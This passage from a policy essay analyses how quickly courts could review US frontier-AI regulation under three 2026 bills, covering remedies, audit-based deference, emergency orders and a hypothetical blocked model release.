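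Deadlines for judges are less reliable, because nobody can fine a court for being late. In the Anthropic litigation, the California court granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued and entered final judgment after 171 days. The D.C. Circuit, which had agreed to hear its case quickly, took 200 days. A motivated court can evidently grant temporary relief within about three weeks, but a full decision on a contested record takes around six months. If judges had to reach that decision in six weeks, they might defer because they had no time to understand the evidence.

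Remand without vacatur saves time after an agency loses in court. If a regulator forgot to answer a comment about its hacking test, developers would keep running the test while officials wrote the answer. The agencies in Jordan's study usually recovered their policies after a remand, so cancelling a rule in the meantime often interrupts protection to get a better explanation.

Leaving a rule in force while the agency repairs it gives the agency little reason to hurry and challengers little reason to sue, since they gain nothing by winning. A court can deal with both problems by ordering that the rule be cancelled automatically if the agency has not repaired it within, say, nine months. This remedy suits a general rule that the agency has not fully explained, but it works badly for an order aimed at one developer, because a developer that officials had punished for its opinions would stay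 under punishment while they looked for a better reason. It also makes no sense if the agency never had the legal power to act.

Congress could instead let the agency issue a rule at once and have it expire after a year unless the agency completes notice and comment. This would correct the fault McGarity found in "interim final" rules, which never have to expire. It would also force officials to revisit each test before it became badly outdated. The main danger is that renewal becomes a formality. Expiry also lets a hostile government remove a rule by doing nothing, which is easier than repealing it and leaves no decision to challenge in court.

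That danger is smaller than it sounds if governments alternate every four years, as in the earlier model of policy reversals. A rule that takes three months to adopt, and lapses on average six months after the other party takes office, is in force for 4 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 4.25 years out of eight. An ordinary rule that takes two years to adopt and two to repeal is in force for four years. The public gets about the same amount of protection, but sooner. However, developers would have less reason to build a testing laboratory for a rule that might lapse, and some would wait to see whether the agency renewed it.

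Deference to technical forecasts saves time only if agencies expect courts to defer, because then they can stop preparing for every imaginable objection. But Stiglitz found no consistent link between official doctrine and how often agencies win, so a cautious lawyer would probably keep adding studies to the record whatever Congress wrote. Judges could make the promise of deference more credible by stating what earns it, such as disclosing how uncertain a forecast is and how the agency's past forecasts turned out. A regulator that had predicted misuse of five models and been right about one would deserve less trust on the sixth, though regulators would have no such record in the first years.

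### Deference earned through audits

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) looks for a way to make review both more informative and less burdensome. He argues that complex problems need expert agencies, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for judges, legislators and the public to understand. Courts have responded by checking agencies' records and reasons instead of the decisions themselves. The resulting requirements have piled up until the process is itself hard to follow. For example, the EPA took three years to change one number, its limit on fine soot, and had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation.

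Caputo thinks AI could make it easier to understand what an agency did, for example by finding the assumptions a long technical record depends on. His legal proposals concern agencies' own use of AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests and versions. A sufficiently important change to the system would count as amending the rule it applies, and would require new procedure. Courts would defer to the agency if it had audited the system properly, rather than because its officials are experts.

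An audit saves time when the regulator can use it for many decisions. If an outside audit of an AI system that scores hacking tests took six months, and the regulator then relied on that system in 30 decisions, the audit would average about six days per decision. The judge in each case would only have to decide whether the audit covered that use of the system and whether the agency had changed anything since. For a regulator whose tests are partly automated, this could be much better than litigating the test's reliability again for every model.

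No court has adopted the standard, so there is no evidence yet on whether it saves time. The standard also depends on auditors who can find faults and are willing to report them. An audit of the test would not reveal why the agency ran it on one company and not another, so an official could harass a critic by running an accurate test only on the critic's models. Courts would need to defer to the agency on the quality of the test but strictly check how it chose its targets.

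The idea of relying on audits of the agency's tools applies only partly to audits of frontier models, for which the July bill creates a market. Federally licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess the largest developers and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill requires these organizations to be independent of the AI industry, but the agency that would benefit from their findings also grants and revokes their licenses. A court should therefore give less weight to an auditor's support for an emergency order than to an auditor's objection to one.

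### Powers and start dates in the three bills

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. The bills would give the regulator different powers, and so would lead to different kinds of lawsuits.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. If Congress gave the agency that power expressly, courts would be much less likely to strike down such limits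 under the major questions doctrine.

Under SAFE, emergency orders, the regulator's most easily abused power, would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could block a model without federal safety standards to measure it against, and without such rules a court would find it harder to detect abuse. A developer that suspected retaliation, for example, could not easily show that the government had departed from its normal practice, because no normal practice would exist yet.

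Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would assess the models, whereas under SAFE the government would test them itself.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), Restrepo described the July version, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Unlike the July bill, the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and other clauses may have changed too. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

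The July version would require the under secretary to write three sets of rules within 180 days: minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks, licensing for verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year. Every rule would go through notice and comment. The fixed waiting periods can take 240 days by Mark and Scher's figures, so the agency would probably have to shorten the White House reviews or miss its deadline before any court became involved.

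A shortage of staff could cause further delay, which lighter judicial review would not prevent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on LessWrong, lists the new office's duties, which include granting licenses, reviewing incident reports, setting and collecting fees, and advising on emergency orders.

The July bill also makes one number harder to change than a court could. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold already misses some leading models. If so, the agency could not correct the problem however good its evidence or however fast it acted, and developers would not even need to sue. Congress could fix this by letting the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it.

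### The July bill's limits on courts

An emergency order under the July bill takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. He needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a provisional order. He must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. He must also notify four congressional committees within three days.

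The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose all the information he relied on, and show that adequate evidence supports the order. This is a real procedural right, and Anthropic had nothing like it before the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. But the hearing officer works for the official who issued the order.

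The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar courts from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The only exception is for claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that says the Secretary is punishing it for a speech is challenging his motive, so the bill, read literally, would make it wait for the final order. A judge might still hear the claim sooner, because courts are reluctant to read statutes as barring constitutional claims.

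Judicial review also never becomes available if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one. He cannot repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits the damage. But he could still keep a favoured company's rival off the market for six weeks without having to defend his reasons before a judge.

After a final order, challengers may sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, and appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days and apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Because challengers can't choose the strictest court, the agency should feel less pressure to prepare for it. This restriction would also have kept a case like Anthropic's out of the California court where the company won.

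Under the bill, the judge may "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only after determining that it is unlawful. Normally, a stay depends largely on the judge's early assessment of the merits. If judges read the bill literally, a developer would need something close to a full decision before getting a stay. At the pace of the Anthropic cases, that would take about six months, twice as long as a final order lasts.

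The Commerce Secretary would make the final decision within the government. He would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. Congress is also less able than it once was to give such a power to officials independent of the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President, as Caputo recounts. Without that protection, early access to a judge becomes more valuable.

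In another respect, the bill restrains the executive considerably. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency section as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the President and allows a developer to sue over any such action taken outside the section. Officials could no longer use export law to stop a model for that reason, as they may have done in June 2026. But they could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the nationality of the users.

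### One blocked release under each bill

Suppose the Secretary decides that a developer's new model would help criminals break into hospital networks, and moves to keep it off the market. The developer believes the real reason is that its chief executive criticized the President. How soon a judge could look at the evidence depends heavily on the bill.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" under SAFE but does not describe the courts' role. The Administrative Procedure Act applies unless a statute replaces it, so the first two rows of the table assume ordinary review. A special review clause like the one in the July FRONTIER bill would change those rows.

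| Bill | What blocks the model | When a judge could first act | What the judge could do early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, under general law | An emergency order | Within days of the order | Suspend the order |
| MONITOR, under general law | The lack of a license | After a refusal, or after an unreasonable delay | Usually, tell the agency to decide again |
| FRONTIER, July version | A provisional order, then a final one | When the Secretary issues a final order, by day 45 at the latest, or never | Suspend the order after finding it unlawful |

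Under the general law, the developer could sue on the day it received the order and ask for emergency relief. The government might call the order preliminary, but an order that immediately forbids a release will usually be final enough to challenge. The agency could require an internal appeal first only if it suspended the order during the appeal. A judge who moved as fast as the California court did in March would rule on a preliminary injunction in the third week. That speed would protect an innocent developer, but it would be dangerous if the order was right, because the judge would have little evidence when deciding whether to allow the release.

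A licensing law reverses the starting position, because the developer may not release the model without approval. An official can therefore block a release by not acting on the application. Courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they allow agencies a good deal of time and rarely tell them what to decide. Even after a formal refusal, a stay would not help the developer, since suspending a refusal does not create a license. The public is therefore well protected during a lawsuit, and strict review adds little delay. The developer mainly needs a deadline for the decision. If an application counted as refused after 60 days without a decision, the developer could at least go to court then.

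Under the July FRONTIER bill, the developer's fastest reliable route is to request a hearing on the first day. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse on day 37 unless he issued a final one. If the developer did not request a hearing, the Secretary could wait until day 45. In either case, the developer could not file an ordinary challenge until the Secretary issued a final order. The controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, and the company's injunction against the earlier measures came on day 27, so both episodes would have ended before a judge could act.

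The July bill does almost the reverse of what the risk of abuse would suggest. It blocks judicial review for the first weeks of a targeted order, where retaliation is most likely, and sends its general rules through the full notice-and-comment procedure, where delay is longest. Wanting to keep judges from suspending a correct order is understandable, but an order can stay in force while a judge reviews it. The bill already says that a lawsuit does not suspend an order, and it sets a high bar for a judge who wants to suspend one.

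Congress could therefore let a judge examine a provisional order from the first day while the order stayed in force. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must already give it the information behind the order, so sharing the same file with a court would take little extra work. The judge could suspend the order only on clear evidence of an improper motive or a lack of legal power, and would leave the technical forecast for the later case. Some early suits would fail because officials had not finished collecting their evidence, and a few would distract staff dealing with a real emergency. But an official who knew a judge might read the file that week would have less reason to issue an order he could not defend.
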